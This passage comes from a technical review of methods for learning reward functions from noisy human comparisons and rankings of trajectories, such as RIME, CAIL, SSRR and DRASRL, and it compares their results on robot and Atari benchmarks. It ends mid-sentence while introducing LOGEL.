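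RIME builds on PEBBLE, a method that collects comparisons while the policy trains. A simulated judge compared short segments by their true return and gave the wrong answer at a fixed rate. The table shows results at a 30% error rate, measured by true return for the first two tasks and success rate for the others.

| Task | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with label smoothing | PEBBLE without the worst-fitting labels | RIME |
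|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 431 | 425 | 572 | 741 |
| Quadruped | 125 | 117 | 295 | 301 |
| Button Press | 22.0% | 27.8% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Hammer | 8.6% | 4.2% | 37.6% | 58.5% |

Label smoothing hardly helped. Dropping the worst-fitting labels did much better, although the limit on how many to drop was 30%, the same as the true error rate. A designer would not normally know that rate. RIME had the highest average on all four tasks, but its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points on Hammer.

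Removing the reversals cut success on Button Press from 80.0% to 51.4%, and removing the warm start cut return on Walker from 741 to 457. RIME also needed many labels to find the errors. On Button Press at the same error rate, it succeeded 38.8% of the time with 10,000 labels and 80.0% with 20,000.

Five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a one-legged robot that was supposed to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 of these labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. The disagreements are not necessarily random errors, because the students may have been applying a sensible standard of their own, as the crystal experts did.

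### Trusting, ignoring or flipping an expert

RIME assesses each label without considering who gave it. If the data identifies who gave each label, the learner can look for patterns in each person's labels. Someone who is consistently wrong is then as useful as someone who is consistently right, because the learner can reverse their answers.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each expert $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$, which can be negative, and learn it together with the reward:

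$$P_k(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B))}}$$

A trust of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. A trust of 0 treats the expert's labels as random, so they don't affect the reward model, and a trust of −1 treats them as reversed. If the model predicts a return for A that is 2 higher than for B, an expert with a trust of 1 should pick A 88% of the time, and an expert with a trust of −1 should pick A 12% of the time.

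The reversal ambiguity appears here too, since changing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, if the experts' comparisons overlap enough, the data determine everything except scale, zero point and direction. They fix the scale by setting the largest absolute trust value to 1. The zero point doesn't matter, and they fix the direction by assuming that most experts are reliable.

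To let the majority decide, they start with equal trust in every expert and a reward of zero everywhere. The first update then works like a vote. They tested this with four simulated experts and 200 runs per setting, and counted how often the learned reward pointed the right way:

| Experts | Large random initial reward | Initial reward of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
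| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

When initialized at zero, the reward follows the majority of experts even when they are wrong. Across every possible mixture of ten experts, it pointed in the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones. Random experts had little effect on the direction unless the other two groups were nearly equal in size.

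The researchers then trained policies with four experts, one of them reversed, each labeling different pairs of trajectories. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, their method succeeded about 85% of the time and RIME about half as often, while PEBBLE's success rate stayed near zero. The difference was much smaller when a random expert replaced the reversed one. Cheng and colleagues designed RIME to handle scattered errors without knowing who supplied each label, so the experiment mainly shows how much that information helps.

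A reversed expert can be more useful than a random one. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, the average return was 533 with two reliable experts, two random ones and one reversed one. Replacing the reversed expert with a third random one lowered it to 263, though each average comes from only five runs.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the label-flip model directly by keeping the same reward network but giving each expert a flip probability instead of a trust value. Both versions can represent reliable, random and reversed experts. With two reliable experts, two random and one reversed, the flip version learned more slowly, leveled off at a return of about 850 and dropped to roughly 700 near the end. The trust version reached about 950 and stayed there. So the flip model can work on trajectories, but it seems harder to train.

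### CAIL: confidence in the demonstrations

*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (CAIL; Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) estimates how far to trust each state-action pair in the demonstrations and weights the pair by that confidence during imitation. The learner can then imitate the good stretches of an otherwise clumsy demonstration.

CAIL learns the weights using a few ranked trajectories. It first makes a trial update of AIRL, the adversarial method that SSRR also starts from, with the current weights. Then it checks how well the resulting reward reproduces the given ranking and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Finally, it repeats the update with the adjusted weights. A state-action pair gains weight if imitating it more would reduce the ranking errors. The ranked trajectories also fix the direction of the reward, and CAIL assumes their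 order is correct.

Zhang and colleagues mixed demonstrations of very different quality and ranked only 5% of them. For the two standard benchmarks, Reacher and Ant, equal shares came from five policies that ranged from worse than random to nearly optimal. CAIL had the highest average return in all four environments, but its lead over the closest competitor was not always statistically significant:

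| Environment | Closest competitor | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, a simulated arm | T-REX | 0.000005 |
| Ant | 2IWIL | 0.14 |
| Panda, a simulated arm | 2IWIL | 0.10 |
| UR5e, a real arm | AIRL | 0.02 |

2IWIL learns from demonstrations with known confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues had only rankings, so they gave it evenly spaced scores, which may have hurt its performance. T-REX received only the ranked 5%, or ten trajectories for Reacher. D-REX and SSRR did poorly, probably because adding noise to a failed demonstration does not reliably make it worse.

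CAIL has a narrower aim than extrapolation. It tries to match a reweighted version of the demonstrations, so it can pick out their best parts but has no direct way to learn behavior that none of them contains. CAIL still beat the other methods when the optimal demonstrations were removed from the Ant data, this time with a p-value of 0.007.

### Which methods infer a full ranking

Every reward model implies a full ranking of trajectories, because it predicts a return for each one. But none of the methods above treats the ranking as the hidden variable. RIME estimates whether each label is right, the trust-or-flip method estimates the reliability of experts, *RE-PO* estimates the reliability of both labels and annotators, and CAIL estimates the value of parts of demonstrations.

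Suppose the labels rank A above B, B above C and C above A. At least one must be wrong. Expectation-maximization with a flip rate of 0.2 and equal initial returns gives each label a 0.8 chance of being right. The labels' effects on the returns cancel out, so these probabilities never change, and they imply an expected 2.4 correct labels when at most two can be correct. A method that assigns probabilities to whole rankings gives 0.27 to each of the three orders that contradict one label and 0.07 to each of the other three, which contradict two. Each label then has a 0.6 chance of being right.

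Some methods for crowdsourced data come closer to this. Hosseini and colleagues describe several, such as Crowd-BT from 2013, that estimate both a score for every item in a fixed collection and the reliability of each worker. The scores give a full ranking, but only of the items in that collection. Training a policy also requires rewards for states that appear in no recorded trajectory.

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) learns rewards from full rankings of robot trajectories. In its model, a person ranks a handful of trajectories by repeatedly choosing one from those that remain. Trajectories with higher returns are more likely to be chosen. The learner is given the ranking, and the hidden variable is which of several people, each with a different reward, produced it.

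### Uncertainty about the reward, with the ranking taken as given

Another group of methods takes the comparisons as given and tries to measure how uncertain the reward remains. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian REX, which draws a large sample of plausible rewards where T-REX learns a single one.

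Bayesian REX first trains a network to summarize each game screen in 64 numbers, then freezes it. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, so only the 64 weights remain uncertain. The method repeatedly proposes slightly different weights and accepts or rejects them according to how well they explain the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula. It adds up each trajectory's features only once, so it can generate 100,000 sampled rewards from 66 comparisons in about five minutes on a laptop. Older Bayesian methods had to train a policy for every proposed reward, which would take more than ten hours per sample on these games.

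A factor in the formula sets the overall confidence in the labels. It is the same for every pair, so it can't single out a bad label.

With the same 12 correctly ranked demonstrations per game as T-REX, policies trained on the average of the sampled rewards beat the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested and beat T-REX in three of them. In Breakout, they averaged 391 points, compared with 221 for T-REX.

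The sample can also reveal rewards that an agent could exploit. In Beam Rider, a policy that does nothing survives until the emulator times out. Its true score was zero, but its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best trained policy in the comparison. Its predicted return at the fifth percentile of the sampled rewards was −1,557, a clear sign that the high average was unreliable.

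The warning was less reliable in Breakout, where the fifth percentile was 1.0 for doing nothing and −370 for a policy that actually scored 401 points. Brown and colleagues then added one trajectory from each of these policies to the ranking, and the figures changed to −13.5 and 289. Uncertainty about the reward can therefore show where another comparison would help. But if an existing comparison is wrong, the whole sample shifts toward rewards that agree with it.

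Lin and Shin (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, propose Gaussian ranking inverse reinforcement learning, which predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for the reward of each state-action pair. The variance is supposed to grow where the ranking is ambiguous, so that the model does not force similar trajectories apart. In their formula, the chance that a trajectory wins is proportional to

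$$\exp\left(\sum_t \mu_t+\tfrac12\sum_t\sigma_t^2\right)$$

The variance counts as a bonus. If two trajectories have the same total mean but total variances of 4 and 0, the more uncertain one wins with probability 0.88, whereas a cautious estimate would be close to one half. The rankings also constrain only the sum of the two terms, so the network can trade mean for variance without changing the fit, yet Lin and Shin train their policies on the mean alone.

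Lin and Shin's model ordered trajectories slightly more accurately than T-REX, with 99.88% accuracy against 99.78% on Hopper, 98.42% against 97.35% on Ant and 98.67% against 98.42% on HalfCheetah. The resulting policies also earned higher returns. But they ranked the demonstrations by the quality of the agents that produced them and did not flip any labels, so these results do not show how well the method works when the ranking is wrong.

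## Does the size of a quality gap matter, or only its direction?

A fitted noise-performance curve ranks noisy trajectories below clean ones and sets how far below they should be. Chen and colleagues credit these distances for much of SSRR's advantage over D-REX. Cui and colleagues (2021) tested SSRR piece by piece and concluded that the direction, "noisier is worse", is what counts. Li, Pan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* that a learner needs the distances too.

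### Replacing the sigmoid

Cui and colleagues worked with HalfCheetah and Hopper, where the demonstrations averaged 1,085 and 1,130. SSRR's results varied widely between runs, so they trained AIRL once, generated one set of noisy trajectories and changed only the regression target. They ran each version three times and reported the average.

They first fitted three other curves to the same proxy returns. The table gives average true returns with standard errors, and the correlation between the learned and true rewards.

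| Fitted curve | HalfCheetah return | Correlation | Hopper return | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (SSRR) | 1,149 ± 945 | 0.965 | 1,917 ± 102 | 0.948 |
| Straight line | 821 ± 209 | 0.934 | 2,447 ± 199 | 0.966 |
| Quadratic | 775 ± 419 | 0.956 | 1,630 ± 340 | 0.949 |
| Exponential | 476 ± 881 | 0.952 | 2,529 ± 315 | 0.966 |

Of the four curves, the sigmoid came first on HalfCheetah and third on Hopper, so its shape does not seem to be special. Hopper is better evidence, because all four curves beat the demonstrations there. On HalfCheetah the curves did about equally badly. Only the sigmoid beat the demonstration on average, and all four did worse than AIRL alone, which averaged 1,873.

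The Hopper results also show that chance in the final policy training can by itself produce gaps of several hundred points between curves. A gently curving exponential is almost a straight line, and the correlations for these two curves differ by less than 0.00002 in each run. The two rewards were therefore probably almost identical, yet the returns differed by 639, 936 and 543 points.

Next, Cui and colleagues chose curves by hand for HalfCheetah, without looking at the proxy returns. All four start at 1 and end at or near 0, but they fall at different speeds:

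| Hand-picked curve | Target at 10% noise | Target at 50% noise | Returns in three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.90 | 0.50 | 3,919; 5,399; 5,522 | 4,947 ± 515 |
| Sigmoid | 0.76 | 0.15 | 2,409; 4,581; 3,137 | 3,376 ± 638 |
| Quadratic | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1,423; 4,073; 2,066 | 2,521 ± 798 |
| Exponential | 0.61 | 0.08 | 3,034; −397; 3,500 | 2,046 ± 1,229 |

Each hand-picked curve did better on average than the fitted curve of the same type. Fitting to proxy returns therefore seems unnecessary on this task, and it may do harm if the first reward distorts the curve. But the two sets of curves also differ in scale, which can affect policy training unless the rewards are rescaled.

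Finally, Cui and colleagues dropped the curve and trained the reward model to match the proxy returns directly. The policies earned −334, −273 and −248 on HalfCheetah and between 1,007 and 1,024 on Hopper, all below the demonstrations. These targets contain plenty of information about the size of quality gaps, but nothing forces them to fall as noise rises. Cui and colleagues suspect that the AIRL reward is too erratic in unfamiliar states. The result is their best evidence that direction matters, since every version with a curve did better on average.

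Still, all of their curves assign a size to each gap. The hand-picked line makes reward drop as much between 0% and 10% noise as between 50% and 60%. The experiments show that these sizes need not come from data, but not that a learner can do without them. If only direction mattered, the four hand-picked curves should have done equally well, but the straight line came first in all three runs. If the curves were equally good, one of the four would win all three runs by chance about one time in 16. The line's success also counts against Cui and colleagues' other suggestion that extrapolation needs a steep drop in reward when noise is added, because the line falls more gently at low noise than the other curves do.

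### Using direction alone

Aux-AIRL, the method that Cui and colleagues propose in place of SSRR, comes closer to a test of direction alone. It picks a noise level $\eta_0$ and adds one term to AIRL's discriminator loss:

$$L_{\text{aux}}=\mathbb{E}_{\eta\ge\eta_0}\left[V(\pi_\eta)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\eta<\eta_0}\left[V(\pi_\eta)\right]$$

Here $V(\pi_\eta)$ is the expected return of the policy with noise $\eta$ under the learned reward. Minimizing the term lowers the predicted return of policies above the threshold and raises it for those below. A policy's distance from the threshold does not affect its weight.

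Aux-AIRL scored 2,192 on HalfCheetah and 1,454 on Hopper, compared with 1,873 and 1,189 for AIRL, so direction alone improved scores by 17% and 22%. But the hand-picked line scored more than twice as high as Aux-AIRL on HalfCheetah, and all four fitted curves outperformed it on Hopper. Aux-AIRL is at a disadvantage in this comparison because its loss still rewards imitation, which Cui and colleagues acknowledge conflicts with extrapolation. They also note that extrapolation is easy in both tasks because both reward running faster.

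### Choosing a reward model by the true return

The same study objects that Chen and colleagues chose which rewards to use for their policy results by how well they correlated with the true reward, which a real user cannot do. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that people mostly learn a reward model because they do not have the true reward, so they can evaluate the model only through the policy it produces. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) calls the related problem of picking a training checkpoint "blind model selection" and proposes dividing the agent's learned reward by the expert's, in the hope that errors in the reward cancel out.

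Chen and colleagues also applied their rule to D-REX, so it gave SSRR no obvious advantage, but it could have made both methods look better than they would be in actual use. None of the six SSRR runs by Cui and colleagues did as well as the original SSRR policy on the same task.

However, the individual runs suggest that the rule may not select good policies even when the true reward is available. The three SSRR runs on HalfCheetah had correlations of 0.971, 0.955 and 0.969, and returns of 1,727, 2,419 and −699, respectively, so the run with the lowest correlation had the highest return. (The third run and a hand-picked curve that returned 2,409 have correlations identical to ten digits, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.) A hand-picked exponential had a higher correlation than all three runs, 0.983, but returned −397.

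The study covers twelve combinations of task and curve, each with three runs. Choosing the run with the highest correlation would have selected the best policy three times, the middle one six times and the worst one three times. Choosing at random would select each four times on average. Correlations in these runs were all between 0.92 and 0.99, and within that range a higher correlation did not predict a better policy. Very low correlations are still a warning sign, as the failed regression onto proxy returns on HalfCheetah had correlations of 0.21, 0.60 and 0.09.

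In their 2021 follow-up to SSRR, Chen and colleagues again trained policies on the rewards with the best correlation. One version averaged a correlation of 0.941 on Ant, but its policy earned 956, less than the average demonstration's 1,298. The original SSRR had the same average correlation on HalfCheetah and earned 2,853. But a HalfCheetah reward with a correlation of 0.996 led to an excellent policy that earned 8,022.

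### How a good score can go with a bad policy

Correlation measures how well a reward scores a given set of trajectories, but nothing keeps a policy trained on the learned reward near those trajectories. Training favors whatever behavior the reward model overrates, perhaps a way of thrashing on the ground that no recorded trajectory contains. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, describes the same problem in language models, where a reward model that is accurate on the original responses may not perform well on those of the optimized policy. It suggests averaging several reward models to reduce the influence of any one model's errors.

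Wrong gap sizes can also mislead a policy even when the order is right. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that scores videos of robots. Robometer gave a random success a higher score than a random failure 85% of the time. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also made the robot open the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. Most failures scored low, but opening the wrong drawer scored almost as high as success. Training on the simulator's own success signal raised the success rate without a clear rise in this error.

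Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalizes departures from the initial policy. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the initial probability of each outcome by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the outcome's reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the robot initially succeeds 17% of the time, opens the wrong drawer 14% of the time and otherwise fails, and that $\beta=1$. Rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 for these outcomes raise the share of wrong drawers to 23%. Rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0 put the outcomes in the same order but lower that share to 12%.

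Gap sizes in the learned reward matter when training can move the policy only a limited distance from where it started. The labels don't necessarily have to include gap sizes for a learner to get them right, since a network trained on comparisons may give outcomes sensibly spaced rewards.

Research on language models also points to problems with measures that count only order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy by the sign of the difference between two rewards, so shrinking every gap a hundredfold leaves it unchanged. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) finds only a weak positive relation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models, using another reward model as a substitute for the true reward. The correlation between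 ranking accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also prove that a mediocre response can delay training for arbitrarily long if it starts out much more likely than the best one. Scoring such a response too low can speed up learning, and errors that preserve the order can slow it down.

### Noise gaps as soft weights

Li and colleagues' method, DRASRL, generates data by adding noise to a cloned policy, as D-REX does. It assumes that the difference in return between two trajectories is proportional to the distance between the policies that produced them. For the robots, this distance is the difference in noise level.

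Li and colleagues support the assumption with a theorem. For policies $i$ and $j$ with expected discounted returns $J_i$ and $J_j$,

$$|J_i-J_j|\le\frac{2\,|r|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D_{\max}$$

where $|r|_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $D_{\max}$ the largest distance between the policies in any state. This is weak support. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor is 20,000, but the returns can never differ by more than 200. The bound is therefore uninformative for distances above 0.01, and the noise levels in the robot experiments were 0.05 apart. An upper bound also allows two distant policies to perform equally well, as they do on the flat part of a noise-performance curve.

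DRASRL doesn't use the distances as targets for returns, because nobody knows the right scale. It uses them to organize the network's internal features. The network turns each snippet into a list of numbers $X$, and the predicted reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. The distance loss compares a snippet with others from every noise level:

$$L_d=-\sum_n(1-D_n)\,\log\frac{e^{X\cdot X_n/\rho}}{\sum_l e^{X\cdot X_l/\rho}}$$

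$D_n$ is the distance to the policy behind snippet $n$, and $\rho$ is a constant. The product $X\cdot X_n$ is large when the two lists are alike, so the fraction is snippet $n$'s share of the total similarity. The loss is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights $1-D_n$. For three snippets at distances of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the ideal shares are about 63%, 31% and 6%. This is a contrastive loss, meaning that it pulls similar items together and pushes different ones apart. Li and colleagues call the weights soft labels, but they measure similarity, not the chance that one trajectory beats another.

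The pairwise logistic loss, added to the distance loss, supplies the direction of the gap. DRASRL also replaces D-REX's network with a transformer that reads five consecutive states at once on the robot tasks. An ablation removes one component at a time to separate the effects of changing the loss and the network. The table gives average true returns over three seeds.

| Task | D-REX | DRASRL without distance loss | DRASRL |
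|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,724 ± 401 | 1,898 ± 64 | 4,956 ± 700 |
| Hopper | 1,316 ± 82 | 1,421 ± 36 | 2,073 ± 354 |
| Beam Rider | 4,675 ± 1,678 | 5,321 ± 878 | 6,157 ± 792 |
| Breakout | 234 ± 157 | 261 ± 200 | 262 ± 149 |
| Pong | 1.3 ± 14.0 | 19.8 ± 2.0 | 17.8 ± 5.9 |
| Q*bert | 21,934 ± 8,230 | 45,284 ± 5,401 | 125,903 ± 47,856 |
| Seaquest | 773 ± 26 | 818 ± 12 | 995 ± 97 |
| Space Invaders | 806 ± 189 | 1,388 ± 392 | 1,641 ± 664 |

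The distance loss accounts for most of the gain on the two robot tasks. DRASRL still earned 3,923 on HalfCheetah when the transformer saw only one state at a time. The distance loss did not help in Pong or Breakout, and the very high scores in Q*bert come from a known loophole in the game.

The ablation does not prove that the sizes of the noise gaps caused the gain. Li and colleagues did not try a contrastive loss with hard labels, which would use only whether two snippets have the same noise level. On the robots, the pairwise loss also discards pairs less than 0.3 apart in noise, as in D-REX, while the distance loss keeps them, so the full method learns from pairs that the other versions do not use.

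### Weighing the two studies

Li and colleagues also reran SSRR and D-REX, which makes it possible to compare three sets of results:

| Experiment | SSRR, HalfCheetah | D-REX, HalfCheetah | SSRR, Hopper | D-REX, Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, selected rewards | 2,853 | 1,619 | 3,298 | 1,574 |
| Cui and colleagues, three runs | 1,149 ± 945 | not tested | 1,917 ± 102 | not tested |
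| Li and colleagues, three seeds | 1,991 ± 734 | 1,724 ± 401 | 1,477 ± 584 | 1,316 ± 82 |

In Li and colleagues' rerun, SSRR's lead over D-REX shrank from 76% to 15% on HalfCheetah and from 110% to 12% on Hopper. These smaller leads are well within the spread between seeds. D-REX scored roughly what it had in 2020, so the leads shrank mostly because SSRR scored lower. SSRR may suit the original setup better, since Li and colleagues generated the demonstrations with a different training algorithm, PPO, and also used it to train the final policies, with a penalty on large actions. SSRR's reward for HalfCheetah had a correlation of 0.986 in the rerun, close to DRASRL's 0.989, but DRASRL's policy scored two and a half times as high.

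The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Cui and colleagues have evidence against estimating the performance curve, and Li and colleagues have evidence for using noise gaps. On HalfCheetah, the best version in each study spaced trajectories in proportion to noise, without measuring how quickly performance falls. The returns were 4,947 and 4,956, though the close match is probably a coincidence because the studies used different demonstrations, noisy data and networks. Both results could mean that rough gap sizes help and accurate ones add little, or that any extra pressure to organize trajectories by noise level helps, whatever gap sizes it uses.

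A larger experiment on robot videos found that training on order as well as size improved results. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) first trained their model only on numerical progress, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 during a successful demonstration. Adding comparisons between trajectories raised Kendall's tau, a measure of correct ordering that runs from −1 to 1, from 0.31 to 0.54 on unfamiliar scenes. Including failed attempts in the comparisons raised it to 0.64. The correlation between predicted progress and time changed little, from 0.93 to 0.95 and then 0.94. In two simulated tasks, policies learned fastest with the full model. Robometer uses progress targets to set the reward and comparisons to shape the shared features, while DRASRL does the reverse. Both methods improved when the second signal was added.

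Researchers could settle the question by changing only the sizes of the quality gaps and keeping the noisy trajectories, the network and the policy training fixed. They would train one reward model on the strict ordering and others on the true noise-performance curve (which a simulator can supply), a straight line, and several curves that fall at randomly chosen rates. If accurate sizes matter, the true curve should beat the random ones. If all the curves do equally well and beat the strict ordering, the benefit comes from regression itself. If the strict ordering does as well as the curves, direction is enough. Distorting DRASRL's weights in the same ways would test its distance loss.

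The noise levels should be unevenly spaced, because with even spacing the pairwise loss already favors roughly equal steps. The tests should include Ant, which neither Cui and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tried, because SSRR succeeded there and D-REX failed on the same trajectories. They would also need many more runs. If returns vary as much as they did in Cui and colleagues' three SSRR runs on HalfCheetah, each version would need about 40 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a 1,000-point difference.

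## What happens when performance does not improve steadily

The dispute over gap sizes depends on the assumption that the index at least orders policies correctly, so that more noise makes a policy worse and more training makes it better. On non-monotonic data the index sometimes gets the order wrong, and then the form of the label matters less than whether the learner has any information besides the index.

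### Four checkpoints

Suppose an observer has trajectories from four checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved during training. The checkpoints' true average returns, from earliest to latest, are 10, 30, 20 and 50. Ranking later checkpoints above earlier ones gets five of the six pairs right and one wrong, because it puts the third checkpoint above the second.

The five correct labels rank both the second and third checkpoints above the first and below the fourth, so they give no evidence that the label comparing the second with the third is wrong. Only the behavior in the trajectories can reveal the error. If the third checkpoint moves much like the first, and the second much like the fourth, a simple reward function may fit the five correct labels but not the wrong one.

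D-REX drops pairs with similar noise levels, and an observer could likewise drop pairs of adjacent checkpoints. That removes the wrong label and leaves three correct ones. But the second checkpoint then appears only as a loser and the third only as a winner, so the pairwise logistic loss still tends to push the third above the second, although no label compares them.

Inferring a latent ranking does not help either, because the six labels are consistent with each other. Under the label-flip model with a flip rate of 0.2, the time order contradicts no labels and the true order contradicts one, so the true order is a quarter as likely as the time order.

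Soft labels based on the time between checkpoints make the error smaller for neighboring checkpoints than for distant ones, but they still rank the later checkpoint higher when it performs worse. If the whole training period corresponds to a gap of 5 in predicted return, the third checkpoint gets a label of 0.84 against the second, whereas the true returns on the same scale would give 0.22. Votes from human judges could also produce a label below one half, because the judges look at the behavior rather than at when the checkpoint was saved.

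The table shows the targets that three kinds of curve would assign if fitted to the true returns by least squares.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 10 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Straight line | 11 | 22 | 33 | 44 |
| Sigmoid | about 20 | about 20 | about 20 | about 50 |
| Any curve that never falls | 10 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The straight line repeats the error, placing the third checkpoint 11 above the second. The best-fitting sigmoid is almost a step, so it nearly closes that false gap, but it also erases the real improvement from the first checkpoint to the second. The last fit can take any shape that never falls. It replaces the out-of-order values, 30 and 20, with their average of 25, so the two checkpoints tie.

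If a curve's target never falls as the index rises, the best it can do when a later checkpoint performs worse than an earlier one is give them equal targets. A sigmoid that rises all the way can only shrink the wrong gap. SSRR's falling curve has the same limit if adding noise happens to improve the policy. Shrinking the gap still helps, since a strict ordering would tend to space the four checkpoints about evenly and so leave a large gap in the wrong direction.

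However, these fits use the true returns, which are normally unavailable. Anyone who had them could train the reward model on 10, 30, 20 and 50 directly and get the order right. In practice the curve has to fit proxy returns, which contain errors. Suppose the true returns were 10, 20, 30 and 50, and a faulty first reward scored the second checkpoint 10 too high and the third 10 too low. The proxy returns would again be 10, 30, 20 and 50, but this time the dip would come from the proxy's errors, and smoothing it out would be correct.

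A curve that can only rise removes real drops in performance along with false ones. A more flexible curve would keep both. Cui and colleagues tried to match proxy returns without any curve and failed, which suggests that the false drops can do a lot of harm.

### How often learners get worse

Slumps like the one in the example are common in the simulated tasks that this research relies on. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with PPO on seven control tasks with 30 runs each. They estimated the true return of every policy along the way from 500 episodes and measured how far each had fallen below the best one so far:

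$$\delta_t=\frac{f^*_t-f_t}{f^*_t-\min(f_t,\bar f_t)}$$

Here $f_t$ is the current policy's return, $f^*_t$ is the best return so far and $\bar f_t$ is the average so far. The measure is 0 when the current policy is the best yet and 1 when its return has fallen to the average or below. The third checkpoint in the example scores 1 because its return of 20 is below the best so far, 30, and equal to the average of 10, 30 and 20. Any value above 0 means an earlier policy was better, so ranking the policies by time would put at least one pair in the wrong order.

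The median was 0.02 for a simple moon-landing task, 0.23 for Hopper, 0.30 for Ant, 0.32 for HalfCheetah and 0.44 for a two-legged walker. A typical HalfCheetah policy had therefore fallen about a third of the way from the best return so far to the average. On Ant and the walker, the values were closest to 1 early in training, the stage that supplies most of the poor trajectories in T-REX's time-based rankings. The measure doesn't count wrongly ordered pairs, so it can't be converted into an error rate for such rankings.

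Echevarrieta and colleagues tried choosing the policy with the best average return over the last 50 training episodes, but this did little to find the peaks in performance because those episodes come from several successive policies. Testing candidates on five separate episodes picked the better policy in 75% of the decided comparisons when degradation was low and 92% when it was high. A few test episodes would often correct a ranking by time in the same way, if the observer could score them using the true reward.

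### Degrading policies without noise

If one index fails, another may work better. In their 2021 follow-up to SSRR, Chen and colleagues kept the sigmoid and the regression but looked for other ways to make policies worse. The resulting method, systematic self-supervised reward regression (S3RR), trains a separate AIRL policy for each level of degradation instead of adding noise to one policy.

The researchers varied AIRL's training in three ways. The first reduced the number of demonstrations from ten to six, three and one. The second shrank the networks from five layers to one. The third penalized the size of the policy network's weights, with penalties from 0.01 to 100. In each case, the researchers assigned the levels in advance, with 0 for the setting they expected to work best and 1 for the one they expected to work worst.

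The table gives the average correlation between learned and true rewards over five trials, and the true return of a policy trained on the learned reward that correlated best with the true one.

| Source of degradation | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah return | Ant correlation | Ant return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
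| Heavier weight penalty | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| Noise (SSRR) | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |
| Average demonstration | – | 803 | – | 1,298 |

The weight penalty was the best index on HalfCheetah and the worst on Ant, where a penalty of 10 gave random behavior but penalties of 1 and 100 worked. The assigned levels ranked the policy trained with a penalty of 100 last, below the random one.

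A falling curve cannot correct this. Suppose both working policies earn 900 and the random one earns 0. The best targets that never rise with the penalty are 900, 450 and 450, which give one working policy the same target as the random one. S3RR is also more vulnerable to such failures than SSRR. One broken policy out of five makes a fifth of its levels unreliable, whereas SSRR applies 21 noise levels to a single policy.

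All three policies on Ant earned less than the average demonstration. Chen and colleagues suggest that the lower correlations may be the cause, but the three policies earned nearly the same return with correlations ranging from 0.74 to 0.94. Since the task gives a reward of 1 per step for staying upright, a return of about 950 over 1,000 steps is roughly what the robot would get for standing still.

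The returns for SSRR come from the 2020 experiments, which used different demonstrations, so the comparison is rough. But the results show that an index can be excellent on one robot and misleading on another. Chen and colleagues conclude that probably no single way of degrading policies suits every task. Without the true reward, a designer would have trouble telling which one suits a given task, and each extra level requires another AIRL run.

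### Modeling the learner's updates

An observer can also drop the assumption that later behavior is better and instead infer what the learner was trying to do when it changed. LOGEL, a method by Ramponi and colleagues, does this by assuming that the learner follows the gradient, the direction in which its expected return rises fastest. The learner can move in that direction and still get worse, usually because it takes too large a step.

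Suppose a learner has a single adjustable number $\theta$ and a true return of $-(\theta-3)^2$, which is highest at $\theta=3$. At $\theta=2$ the return is −1 and the gradient is 2. With a learning rate of 1.5, the learner moves by 3 to $\theta=5$, where the return is −4. A ranking by time would put the second policy above the first. An observer who knows the learning rate can instead divide the step of 3 by 1.5 to recover the gradient of 2. If the return has the form $-(\theta-c)^2$, that gradient implies that $c$ is 3, so the observer can recover the correct goal even though the step made performance worse.

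LOGEL does this with many parameters at once. It describes the reward as a weighted sum of known features and looks for the weights $\omega$ that best explain the observed steps:

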